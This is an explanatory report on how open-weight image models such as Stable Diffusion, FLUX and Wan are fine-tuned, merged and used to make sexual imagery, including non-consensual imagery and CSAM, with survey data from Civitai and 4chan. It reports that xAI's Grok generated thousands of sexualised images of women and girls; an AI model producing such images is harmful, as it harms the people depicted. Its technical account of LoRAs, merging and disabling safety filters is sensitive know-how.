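# Pornographic use of open image models, and the response of model licences and hosting platforms

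## What are open image models, and what kinds of sexual content are made with them?

Open image models are AI systems that turn written descriptions into pictures and that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The best known, Stable Diffusion, came out in August 2022. Others include FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Wan, a family of video models from the Chinese company Alibaba. People use them for illustration, design and research, and to make sexual images. Some show invented adults, or real adults who agreed to appear. Others show real people who did not agree, and researchers call these images non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Others are child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

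An open image model is more exactly called an open-weight model, because its developer publishes a file of its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its output. Many people call these models "open source", but most developers do not release their training data or training code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts.

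### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Developers make them by adding random noise to a huge collection of captioned images and training a neural network to remove it. The network gradually learns which shapes, colours and textures go with which words.

To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise. According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025), software breaks the user's prompt into small pieces called tokens, and the model matches these to visual concepts from its training. It then removes the noise a little at a time, and each step brings the picture closer to the meaning of the prompt. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image and expands it to full size only at the end, which is a large part of why it can run on a home computer. A diffusion model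 can also start from an existing photograph and redraw all or part of it. One application of this is nudification, the use of AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed.

Because the model works from general patterns, it can combine things that never appeared together in its training images, such as an astronaut and a horse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that a model that has learned from harmless pictures of children and from adult sexual images may be able to merge the two, even if its developer kept all abuse material out of the training data.

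### Open weights and hosted access

Many image generators are online services. Midjourney, for example, runs on its maker's computers. The company receives every prompt and can refuse it, check the finished image, keep a record and close the accounts of users who break the rules. It can also change the model for every user at once. It can do all this because it controls every point of access, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains.

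Once someone downloads an open image model, no central authority can restrict what they do with it, Ó Ciardha and colleagues write. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the company's model as a file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". The company released it with a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and with a safety checker, a separate program that inspects finished images and blocks unwanted ones. The company said users could readily adjust the checker's settings, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that users can also disable such filters with minor changes to the code.

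Stability AI also offered Stable Diffusion through its own hosted website, DreamStudio. "Open" and "hosted" therefore describe ways of accessing a model, and a model can be both.

Publishing a model also cannot be undone. A website can delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere or keep one at home. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern for the same reason. But open models also let researchers and small firms study and adapt large models they could never afford to train, and let users keep private data on their own machines.

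A company that hosts its own model can restrict what people make with it, but does not always do so effectively. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on a closed model. In December 2025 it produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls for users of the social network X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a 24-hour analysis by the independent researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that the chatbot was generating about 6,700 images an hour. On 9 January X limited the chatbot to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the model through Grok's own website and app. xAI had the power to close those routes too, but a developer has no such power over a model that users have downloaded.

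### From developer to user

There are usually several parties between the company that trains a model and the person who gets a picture from it. In a document for the US House of Representatives, Stability AI (2023) described how the company releases a model, other developers adapt it or build it into applications, and users reach it through those applications.

A developer trains the base model, the general model that others adapt. Someone else, often a hobbyist, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a chosen set of images. The result may be a complete new model or a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes the base model's behaviour. That person uploads the file to a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. Civitai and Hugging Face are the main hubs in the West, and ModelScope and LiblibAI are Chinese ones. A hosted generator may take a model from a hub and offer it through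 a web page or an app, often for a fee. The user types a prompt or uploads a photograph. A user with the right hardware can instead run the model at home, where nobody else sees the prompt or the picture.

Ding and colleagues map 11 categories of technology behind AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery, including some that don't handle models, such as search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and payment processors. They cite the publication Indicator, which audited 85 nudification websites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account.

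With so many parties involved, it is often unclear who is responsible for a given image. Ding and colleagues note that several US states have made it a crime to create AI-generated intimate images but have not clearly defined who counts as the creator. The creator could be the user alone, or also the app's operator, the person who fine-tuned the model, or the original developer.

### Three kinds of sexual content

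Fictional or consensual adult material shows either invented adults or real adults who agreed to the image. Many countries allow adult pornography within limits such as obscenity law and age checks, and the same limits generally apply to generated pictures of invented adults. Some countries ban pornography altogether.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) shows a real, identifiable person who did not agree to it. Ding and colleagues use the term for making such an image, sharing it, and threatening to do either for money. The image need not be convincing. The face-swaps of the 2010s were often crude but still severely harmed the people in them. Campaigners object to the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" wrongly implies consent.

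The Take It Down Act of May 2025, the first US federal law on NCII, requires public platforms to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours, whether it is real or AI-generated. This requirement took effect in May 2026. Ding and colleagues criticise the law for addressing only distribution, because victims must still find and report each image while the tools for making new ones stay available.

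Consent is irrelevant to CSAM because a child cannot give it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues define AI-generated CSAM as any sexually explicit visual depiction of a child created or edited with AI. The UK AI Security Institute states that making or possessing CSAM is illegal under British law however it was produced, even if the child depicted does not exist. Not every country has a law this broad.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the argument, made by some people, that wholly invented images harm nobody and might even divert offenders from real children. Offenders use AI to make new images of known abuse victims and to blackmail children, and realistic fakes slow down police trying to identify real victims. The researchers also argue, more cautiously, that the material may draw some people towards offending, but the case for a ban does not depend on this.

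The categories can overlap. A nudified photograph of a 15-year-old is both NCII and CSAM, and a classmate may have made it. In a survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children.

Even so, a rule against one kind of content can miss the others. A ban on sexual images of real people does not cover images of an invented child, and a ban on CSAM does not protect an adult whose colleague has nudified a holiday photograph. If a hub prohibits only explicit pictures, a model that reproduces a particular woman's face can stay up as long as its sample images show her clothed, although a user may later combine it with a sexual model. A ban on all sexual content would cover the output in all these cases, but it would also remove lawful material that many adults want.

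### The dispute over lawful adult material

The usual defence of AI-generated adult content is that adults may decide for themselves what to look at. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive gave this reason when he announced erotica for verified adult users of ChatGPT. Performers and producers sometimes make a related argument about expression. 404 Media's *Homemade Porn Site Promises Not to Train AI on Performers* reported a complaint from Lustery, a site for home-made pornography, that AI services which censor sexual content "reinforce control over people's freedom of sexual expression". Also, no performer has to appear on camera to make a picture of an invented adult.

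Demand for pornography is large. The most popular pornography site had 3.3 billion page views in February 2026, against 1.2 billion for Netflix, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). But the big AI companies have been wary of meeting that demand. OpenAI delayed its adult mode twice, then shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Such decisions probably push some lawful users towards open-weight models, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

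Most of the objections concern the images used to train the model. A model can draw a nude body only because its training data contained nude bodies, and the people in those pictures rarely agreed to this use. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes nudification tools as "remixing existing photos of nude bodies". This is a loose description of diffusion, but the tools do depend on photographs of real people, many of them sex workers. Adult creators have also been harmed more directly, by finding their own bodies in deepfakes under someone else's face. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) says AI has made this problem significantly worse. Such an image wrongs both people, but most discussion of NCII considers only the one whose face appears. Lustery's complaint about censorship came with a new contract clause in which the site promises performers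 that it will not use AI to replace them or to create more content from their videos without their consent.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that LAION-5B, the public collection of captioned images used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, contained links to CSAM. Its maintainers later released a cleaned version, but models trained on the original are still in circulation. A picture of an invented adult can therefore come from a model trained partly on images of abuse.

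Strike 3 Holdings, an adult-film company, has sued Meta for copyright infringement, accusing it of downloading the company's films through the file-sharing system BitTorrent to train AI. On 11 June 2026 a federal judge in California, Eumi Lee, refused to dismiss the case, according to Courthouse News' *Meta can't dodge porn producer's copyright claims over AI training*. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Fails to Escape Porn Maker’s AI-Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Lee relied on a pattern in the downloads. Internet addresses allegedly linked to Meta had fetched files with similar names on the same day, which suggested an automated search by keyword. The ruling lets the claim go forward but does not establish that Meta trained a model on the films or that doing so would be unlawful.

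Another concern, which would remain even if every training image were licensed, is how the images portray people. Global Voices' *AI porn isn't regulated* (2026) argues that the lack of regulation makes it possible to exploit queer bodies, at a time when "lesbian" and "transgender" are the two most-viewed categories on Pornhub.

### From Stable Diffusion to video

Sexual deepfakes are older than open image models. In December 2017 Reddit users were already putting celebrities' faces on nude bodies with face-swapping software, which took skill and gave uneven results. Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion to about a thousand researchers in August 2022, and ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that it lacked the filters OpenAI's DALL-E 2 used to block images of public figures. The public release followed on 22 August and ran on most recent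 consumer hardware, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). Within weeks, users of the message board 4chan were making explicit images with it, and Civitai opened before the end of the year. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) in July 2023 and FLUX in August 2024 were better base models, and hobbyists adapted both. In 2025 and 2026 attention moved to models that alter or animate an existing photograph. Grok's image editing caused the scandal of December 2025, and Alibaba's Wan made it possible to generate video on home computers. Wan's developers reported filtering inappropriate content out of the training data, but others fine-tuned the model to produce it anyway. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on 4chan, found that the most used models there were all open, chiefly the Stable Diffusion family and Wan.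 For still images, people relied heavily on models fine-tuned on a particular person, and SDXL was more common for celebrities than for others. Turning a photograph into a video requires no such fine-tuning, so anyone with a single picture online could be targeted.

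## How does a general image model become one that makes sexual images?

Usually someone trains the model further on sexual pictures, or adds a small file that somebody else has trained. The added training covers what the base model draws badly or not at all. The base model still supplies most of the finished picture, such as light, rooms, faces and the general build of the body.

### What a base model can already draw

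Several popular base models can draw nudity without any fine-tuning. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models, five from Hugging Face and five fine-tunes from Civitai, with prompts for sexual, violent or personally sensitive images. None refused a prompt, because models of this kind turn any prompt into some picture. But fine-tuning made a difference. A classifier judged 55% of the images from the newest base model, Stable Diffusion 3, to be safe, but only 18% of those from one of the Civitai fine-tunes.

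Schneider and Hagendorff infer from the models' mistakes that the training data contained many more nude women than nude men. Images of nude women always showed female anatomy, but about 12% of the images of nude men showed female genitals, and more than half cut the figure off at the waist. White people appeared in 41% of the sexual images and Black people in 8%, although the prompts did not mention race.

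Base models also differ in how readily they produce sexual images. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 kept producing sexual pictures even when the prompt asked for clothes. For 19 of 21 sexually explicit prompts, SDXL produced harmless pictures that only partly matched the request. Schneider and Hagendorff included SDXL among the models that complied, so the result probably depends on the prompts and on what counts as unsafe. Still, partial matches are what one would expect from a model trained on little sexual material, which fine-tuning can supply.

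Base models are also poor at drawing particular people, unless those people are famous. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures of a person the training data must contain before a model can reproduce that person's face. Because training a series of models would have cost too much, they took three finished versions of Stable Diffusion, counted the training pictures of several hundred celebrities and politicians, and compared generated portraits with real ones. The resemblance rose sharply at between 234 and 527 pictures, depending on the version and the group. One apparent exception was an actress whom the model drew well with only 172 pictures counted, but the captions of more than 12,000 others spelled her name differently.

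Few private people have hundreds of captioned pictures in a public training set. Even for public figures, Schneider and Hagendorff found most results unrecognisable or unrealistic. They asked for images of people doing things, such as smoking or fighting, which are harder to generate than the close-up portraits Verma and colleagues asked for. A base model alone is therefore a poor tool for making sexual images of a real person.

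### Full fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, as in the original training, the model removes noise from a captioned picture, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the model's output shifts towards the new pictures.

A fine-tuned model needs far fewer pictures than one trained from nothing because it keeps most of what it learned before. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model on only three to five photographs of one subject, such as a dog, and linked that subject to a rare word that previously had almost no meaning for the model. A prompt containing the word then produced that dog in new places and poses. The photographs supplied the individual animal's markings, and the model's general knowledge of dogs supplied the rest. For the same reason, a fine-tuned model can place a person in a scene that nobody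 photographed.

Training on so few pictures can also damage a model. Ruiz and colleagues found that their model gradually lost the ability to draw other dogs and tended to repeat the poses in the photographs. They reduced both problems by also training it on pictures of ordinary dogs that it had generated beforehand.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a checkpoint as large as the original. The main network of SDXL has 2.6 billion weights, according to Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*. At two bytes per weight, each new version of that network takes up 5.2 gigabytes. Training needs several times that much memory, because the software also records how each weight is changing. Hobbyists therefore needed a method that used less memory and storage.

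### LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, solved this problem for language models, and image-model users later took up their method. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small correction to them. A neural network keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix W that it adapts, LoRA uses the formula

W' = W + (α/r)BA

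Here W' is the adapted matrix, and B and A are thin matrices whose product is a full-sized matrix of corrections. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. The constant α scales the corrections.

A matrix in SDXL can have 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, and full fine-tuning would adjust all 1,638,400 of its weights. With a rank of 16, B is 1,280 by 16 and A is 16 by 1,280. Each contains 20,480 numbers, so training adjusts 40,960 in total, or 2.5% as many as full fine-tuning.

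The correction can still change every weight in W, but not all of them independently, because each of its 1,280 rows is a mixture of the same 16 rows in A. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task takes only a few such coordinated changes. In their experiments with language models, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better, and a rank of one or two was sometimes enough.

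For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adaptations and the model they share would take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. They also cut the memory needed for training by more than two-thirds. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, concluded that the same savings bring training for image models within reach of a consumer-grade computer.

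A small file is also easy to upload, copy and keep. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) surveyed image models advertised for uses that the hubs prohibit or restrict. About three-quarters of the models were for sexual uses, and 95% of all those surveyed were LoRAs.

Because a LoRA is a correction added to the base model, a user can add several at once:

W' = W + s₁Δ₁ + s₂Δ₂

Each Δ is the correction from one LoRA, and each s is the strength at which the user applies it. One LoRA might hold an art style and another a face. Different people can make them independently, and neither LoRA has to be sexual if the checkpoint can already make sexual images. The arithmetic is the same whether the result shows an invented adult, a real woman who did not agree to it, or a child. Combining two LoRAs can spoil the picture if they change the same weights in opposite directions.

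Many fine-tunes have a trigger word that calls up what they have learned, much like the rare word in DreamBooth. Wang and colleagues found trigger words listed for 77% of the models in their survey. They also tested 170 of these models and 18 base models on harmful prompts, and had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07, while the fine-tunes averaged 3.42 on prompts in their own speciality and 3.49 with their trigger words.

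That gap is smaller than one might expect, but the comparison is rough. The base models' average seems to cover every kind of harmful prompt, including violence and deception, and some of the base models were probably adapted models themselves. Trigger words also lowered the score for how well the picture matched the request, from 2.91 to 2.66 across all the prompts, including those outside a model's speciality. This happened because they pulled the picture towards the subject of the fine-tune.

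### Merging

Merging combines two or more existing models into a new one, with no further training and no pictures. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, describe the simplest method, a weighted average:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

θ₁ and θ₂ stand for all the weights of the two parent models, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the share of the first. Suppose that a certain weight was 0.50 in the base model, that one parent's training raised it to 0.60, and that the other parent's training left it alone. An equal merge gives 0.55, so half of the change survives. Another method, task arithmetic, works out how each parent differs from the base and adds those differences back to the base. At full strength it would give 0.60.

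If two parent models are the same base model with different LoRAs, averaging the whole models gives the same result as averaging the two LoRAs' corrections to the base weights, according to *ScoreFusion* (2024). The base weights are identical in both parents, so averaging leaves them unchanged.

Averaging generally requires models that descend from the same base. Networks trained separately may store the same feature in different places, in which case their average is close to meaningless. Even related models can clash. *OptIMerge* (Shah, Pokle and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of models that had learned different kinds of image repair, such as one that removed blur from camera movement and one that removed blur from poor focus. Plain averaging damaged the results because the two models had stored conflicting information in the same parts of the network. Those models had been fully fine-tuned,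 whereas LoRAs for image models usually change only the attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another and to the prompt, so LoRAs would not clash in quite the same way.

Merging caught on quickly. Akiba and colleagues write that for some time the most popular Stable Diffusion models were merges made by enthusiasts, rather than base models or ordinary fine-tunes. Wang and colleagues identified only 211 merges in their survey, but they relied largely on what uploaders disclosed, so the true number is probably higher.

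Merging also makes a model's origins hard to trace. A merged model has no training set of its own, and the models it combines may be merges too. Someone whose photographs were used to train one of those earlier models would have little chance of finding out.

### How a family grows from one base

Podell and colleagues complained that closed models prevent the community from building on them, and released the weights of SDXL. Others soon built on it. Park, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Illustrious*, kept SDXL's design and trained it on 7.5 million to 20 million pictures, depending on the version. Many came from Danbooru, a public collection of anime art that volunteers label in detail. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Anlatan also built its anime generator from SDXL. Pony, named after the *My Little Pony* cartoons,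 is also based on SDXL, while NoobAI is based on Illustrious.

These models can draw much that is not sexual, but their training prepared them for sexual use better than SDXL's did. Park and colleagues never dropped labels for provocative content during training. They reasoned that a model that had learned these labels exactly would be easier to steer away from such content, but that precision also helps users who want to generate it.

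A descendant becomes a new base when training has changed it so much that add-ons made for the original no longer work well on it. A LoRA is a correction to one particular set of weights, and Illustrious's weights differ greatly from those of SDXL, the model it was trained from. A LoRA made for SDXL will still load in Illustrious, because the matrices are the same size, but its effect may be weak or distorted. Illustrious also responds best to prompts written in the short tags used on Danbooru. People therefore train new LoRAs on Illustrious directly. As these accumulate, they attract more users, who make more LoRAs, and the hubs start to list the model as a separate base.

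Wang and colleagues found that this had happened on a large scale. Of the 22,135 models in their survey with a stated base, 7,917 were built on Illustrious and 4,779 on Pony. Both bases descend from SDXL, so at least 57% of these models do too, and any ranking of base models will depend on whether the researcher counts such descendants separately. SDXL gave mostly harmless pictures in one of the tests described above, but it became the ancestor of the largest family. A base model's tendency to draw sexual images at release is therefore a poor guide to what others will later do with it.

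Video models show a similar concentration. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a few open-weight models account for most of the model variants and videos in prominent online communities for sexual AI video. Wan is one of the models these communities use disproportionately.

### From many photographs to one

A real-person model learns a likeness from example photographs and stores it in its weights. A model trained on a single photograph tends to reproduce that photograph, because one angle, one light and one expression aren't enough to distinguish the person's lasting features from those of the moment. With more pictures, training can separate the two. Ruiz and colleagues used three to five, but they tested their method on objects and pets, and people notice small errors much more readily in a human face. Hawkins and colleagues read the descriptions of real-person models and found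 that some of the most popular were trained on about 200 photographs, though many makers said 20 had been enough.

This requirement gave only a little protection to people with few pictures online. Many people have posted more than 20 photographs of themselves, and Hawkins and colleagues found a model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers filed under "Celebrity". Private people were protected more by the effort involved, because someone had to collect the photographs and train a separate file for each target. People had most reason to do this for a famous woman, whose model thousands of strangers might download.

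Image-editing models make that work unnecessary because they take the photograph as an input each time someone uses them. One example is FLUX.1 Kontext, a general-purpose editor from Black Forest Labs. According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), the model converts the photograph and a written instruction into tokens, joins them in a single sequence, and generates a new picture from both. Its weights need not contain anything about the person, since the face comes from the photograph. The developers designed the model to keep a character consistent through several edits, and it takes three to five seconds per image. A clothing shop could use it to show one person in a dozen different coats.

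Nudification can require even less of a model, which may only have to replace the clothed part of the photograph with an invented body, leaving the victim's real face in place.

An image-to-video model uses a photograph as a reference frame and generates the frames around it. It invents the movement and anything the photograph does not show, based on what it learned about people in general. For customers who pay for hosted access, *From Celebrities to Anyone* puts the cost of a clip from one recent version of Wan at about 17 times that of an image. Running a video model at home takes about three times as much graphics memory as running SDXL.

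The sexual content still has to come from the weights, so people fine-tune editing and video models as well. Once someone has trained such a model, anyone who downloads it can make sexual images or videos of any person without more training. They need only one photograph of that person, such as a staff portrait, a holiday snap or a school photograph.

The targets on 4chan are consistent with this account. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, people who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets on one 4chan board in early 2026, and 60.3% of those in videos. The researchers contrast this with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of the difference arises because the earlier studies covered model hubs, where uploaders favour well-known faces, and a marketplace that accepted only celebrities as targets. On the 4chan board, users can ask for images of anyone.

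A comparison within the board avoids this problem. SDXL, for which many celebrity LoRAs exist, accounted for 36.4% of the fully generated images of celebrities but 18.2% of those of other people. Wan, which needs only one photograph, accounted for 61.0% of the videos of celebrities and 70.7% of those of other people. These figures depend on software that estimates which model made an image and whether its subject is famous, and the celebrity classifier was right for 88 of 100 test images. Errors at that rate would reduce the difference between the two groups but would be unlikely to produce a gap as large as SDXL's.

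## How common is this use, and who is depicted?

Nobody can count the sexual images that people make at home with open image models, because the images can stay on their computers. Researchers instead count the models, pictures and requests that people post publicly. On Civitai, the most active hub for image models, 80% of the pictures that users posted in December 2024 had a rating above PG. About 15% of the add-on files there reproduced a real person's likeness, nearly always a woman's. On a 4chan board where users ask strangers for nudified pictures, most of the resulting pictures show people who are not famous.

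### Pictures posted on Civitai

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) uses the records of 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models that users had published on Civitai by 19 January 2025. Civitai gives each image a rating from PG to XXX, loosely based on American film ratings. In January 2023, 41% of new images had a rating above PG. The share passed 70% in April 2024 and was 80% that December.

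Monthly uploads grew from about 27,000 images to 5.5 million over the same two years. Sexual images increased much faster than others, with images rated above PG growing about 400-fold and PG images about 72-fold.

The 80% counts all pictures rated above PG, including some that are only suggestive, so it is not the share that is pornographic. Civitai assigns the ratings mostly with image-recognition software, and Wagner and Cetinic note that such software wrongly flags pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. Most pictures on the site show women, so this error probably inflates the figure. A constant error could not explain the near doubling, but a change in Civitai's software might explain part of it.

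The figure also covers only what people chose to post. Sexual images attract more reactions on Civitai, which encourages their makers to share them. Someone who generates a picture for a company brochure has little reason to post it, and people who make illegal images have good reason not to.

Wagner and Cetinic used software to estimate the age and sex of the figures in a sample of 40,636 images. It found 29,073 figures, with about six women for every man. The average estimated age was 24 for the women and 31 for the men. Of the images showing women, 85% were rated above PG, compared with 74% of those showing men. Many of the figures are invented, and some are half cartoon, so the estimated ages are only a rough guide to what the makers wanted.

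### Models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14,908,183 downloads in total. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened, and users added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Wagner and Cetinic instead counted add-on files that Civitai's own records flagged as depicting a "person of interest", and found 33,804, or 15.27% of all add-on files on the site. The two totals are close, but both omit any model that had neither label. Both also predate Civitai's ban on such models.

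A model of a real person need not be sexual, and its tags are a poor guide to its purpose. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had "nude". But Civitai already prohibited sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave out explicit tags, and 2,975 of the models did have a tag identifying the person as a porn performer. The download count doesn't show how many people made NCII or how many images they made, since one copy can produce thousands of images or none.

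The often-quoted figure that 96% of these models depict women comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, excluded those with few downloads, and reviewed the remaining 15,349 by hand. They identified 2,083 models of real people, of which 2,008 depicted women, 74 men and one a non-binary person. They judged sex from the name. On Civitai, models of women received 98.4% of the downloads in this group.

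Among the hundred most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted women. Of the hundred, 46 depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 porn performers and 13 internet personalities. Wagner and Cetinic found a similar pattern in a larger group. They used three language models to infer who each real-person model depicted from its name and tags, and kept a result only if at least two gave the same name and country and all three gave the same sex. This left 8,243 people, most of them associated with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and other rich countries. Actors were the largest group for both sexes, followed by porn performers among the women and public figures among the men.

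This method can recognise only people with a public record. A search for the tag "Celebrity" has a similar bias, though some uploaders use the word loosely. For example, more than a thousand of the models Hawkins and colleagues counted also had an Instagram tag.

### Models advertised for restricted uses

Wang and colleagues surveyed models advertised for restricted uses on eight hubs up to 31 May 2026. The survey contains 23,947 entries, of which 22,806 are LoRAs. Sexual uses account for 75.74% of entries and copyright infringement for 37.85%, with some models in both groups.

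The three-quarters figure for sexual models covers only models that advertised a restricted use. The researchers searched the hubs for 99 words taken from the hubs' own rules, such as "NSFW" and "weapon", and found 42,906 possible models. An AI classifier reduced these to 28,948 that turn text into images, then kept the ones that advertised a restricted use. A LoRA for watercolour landscapes would not have entered the sample, so the study has no figure for all the models on a hub.

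Hawkins and colleagues started from a more general collection, and only about 4% of their 15,349 models had names that marked them as sexual. That figure is surely too low, because they searched only for a handful of words and the names of porn performers, and many uploaders avoid both. The true share on the big hubs probably lies between 4% and 76%.

The total of 23,947 also counts each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, as a separate entry. Of these entries, 9,760 were labelled as copies from elsewhere. The number of distinct models must therefore be well below the total.

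The definition of a restricted use is also broad, because the researchers counted a model if it fell under the rules of any of seven hubs. The largest sexual subgroup contains 17,499 models that advertise sexualised poses, camera angles or props. According to the researchers' comparison of policies, LiblibAI, ModelScope and SeaArt restrict this content, but Civitai and Hugging Face do not. A LoRA for pin-up poses on Civitai therefore counts towards the total without breaking Civitai's rules. A narrower subgroup, for explicit anatomy, bodily fluids and fetishes, contains 9,623 models, or 40% of the total. Another 1,105 advertised sexual contexts involving minors. The classifier worked from descriptions and sample pictures, so this count does not show how many produce illegal material.

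The survey found 935 models that reproduced real people, compared with 33,804 on Civitai sixteen months earlier. Civitai's ban must explain some of the difference, but the two searches were too different for the numbers to show a trend. A search for words such as "nudify" will usually miss a model whose title is simply a woman's name. The classifier also overlooked some names that uploaders had disguised, for example by replacing letters with digits.

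The survey leaves out models that only edit existing images or generate video, which are the main tools for abusing someone with a single photograph. It also misses any model whose uploader left its purpose out of the description. Wang and colleagues call their total a lower bound for this reason. The total could still exceed the number of models that break a hub's rules, because a model can serve these uses without breaking them.

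The number of models found on each hub also varies for reasons unrelated to the hub's policies. The survey found 10,678 models on Civitai, 1,708 on LiblibAI, 621 on Hugging Face and only 20 on ModelScope. The researchers' example keywords are in English, and a Chinese uploader might well describe a model in other words.

### Do the models do what they advertise?

Wang and colleagues tested the harmfulness of base models and adapted models, choosing up to 11 adapted models for each of 17 types of restricted use. They gave every model the same 34 prompts, two for each type. An AI model scored the pictures out of 5, and it agreed well with two human experts on a sample of 100. Base models averaged 3.07, while adapted models averaged 3.42 on prompts in their own speciality and 3.49 when trigger words were added.

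Most of this gap disappears when both groups of models are given the same prompts. Across all 34 prompts, the adapted models averaged 3.12 without trigger words, only 0.05 more than the base models. The researchers don't report the base models' score on just the adapted models' specialities. Many of the adapted models advertise several sexual uses at once, so sexual prompts probably make up a larger share of the 3.42 average than of the 3.07 average. If such prompts score highly with any model, part of the apparent gain comes from the prompts.

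The choice of models also limits the experiment. Only five of the 17 types are sexual, so a model for spam or political misinformation was as likely to be selected as one for explicit images. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that adapted models do somewhat more of what their uploaders promise, but it cannot measure how much better a sexual fine-tune is at producing sexual images than its base model.

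### Requests on 4chan

*From Celebrities to Anyone* examines finished images, which are closer evidence of actual use than a hub's records of which models people can get. Its researchers copied 3,661 archived threads from 4chan's board for adult requests, covering the 41 days from 27 January to 8 March 2026. Users there typically post a photograph of a clothed person and ask for a sexual version, which another user with the right software may provide.

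The researchers used a series of classifiers to pick out sexual images, then those made with AI, and then real photographs edited to remove the clothes. This gave 15,902 images. They also checked 200 videos by hand and found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all 8,203 videos, for a total of 24,105 items.

That is about 590 items a day on one board. *From Celebrities to Anyone* also cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or more than 270,000 a day. A single hosted model with weak controls can evidently produce far more than a community of hobbyists, even though "sexualised" is a broader category than the board's explicit images and the board is only one of many places where people share such material.

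People other than celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the images and videos, and they almost certainly make up a larger share of the people targeted. The researchers identified 2,700 celebrities, who appeared in about four items each on average, and the 50 most targeted accounted for 38% of all celebrity items. Other people mostly appeared in a few items within a single thread.

Classifier errors could push the figure the other way. An AI model tried to recognise each face, and the researchers counted anyone it failed to recognise as a non-celebrity. Their definition of a celebrity includes influencers with more than 10,000 followers, many of whom an AI model would not recognise, so some of the "non-celebrities" are likely to be minor public figures.

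Private people feature more heavily in the requests. Of the 16,876 requests that the researchers identified, 74.75% asked for images of someone who was not a celebrity. Face-comparison software found replies to 22.6% of all requests, which is probably an undercount because the software needs a clear view of the face. It found replies to 25.2% of requests for celebrities and 21.7% of requests for other people.

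A few prolific users who make the images also influence who becomes a target. Six of the ten most active named providers had opened threads on the board with their own rules about whom they would depict. Some refused celebrities and wanted only people the requester knew, and some asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester.

### Why hubs show celebrities and the board shows private people

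The difference starts with who chooses the target. Uploaders to a hub want downloads, so they favour famous people, and publishing a model of a colleague might also reveal who made it. On a request board, the requester chooses the target and needs only one photograph and a stranger willing to make the image.

The hub studies' methods add to the contrast, because researchers who look for a "Celebrity" tag, or who ask language models to identify a name, will mostly find celebrities.

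Evidence from the 4chan board suggests that the difference is not just a product of these methods. Users there posted links to 864 sexual LoRAs of particular people, 98.6% of which depicted female celebrities (492 different women). But most of the images on the board in the same weeks showed people who were not celebrities.

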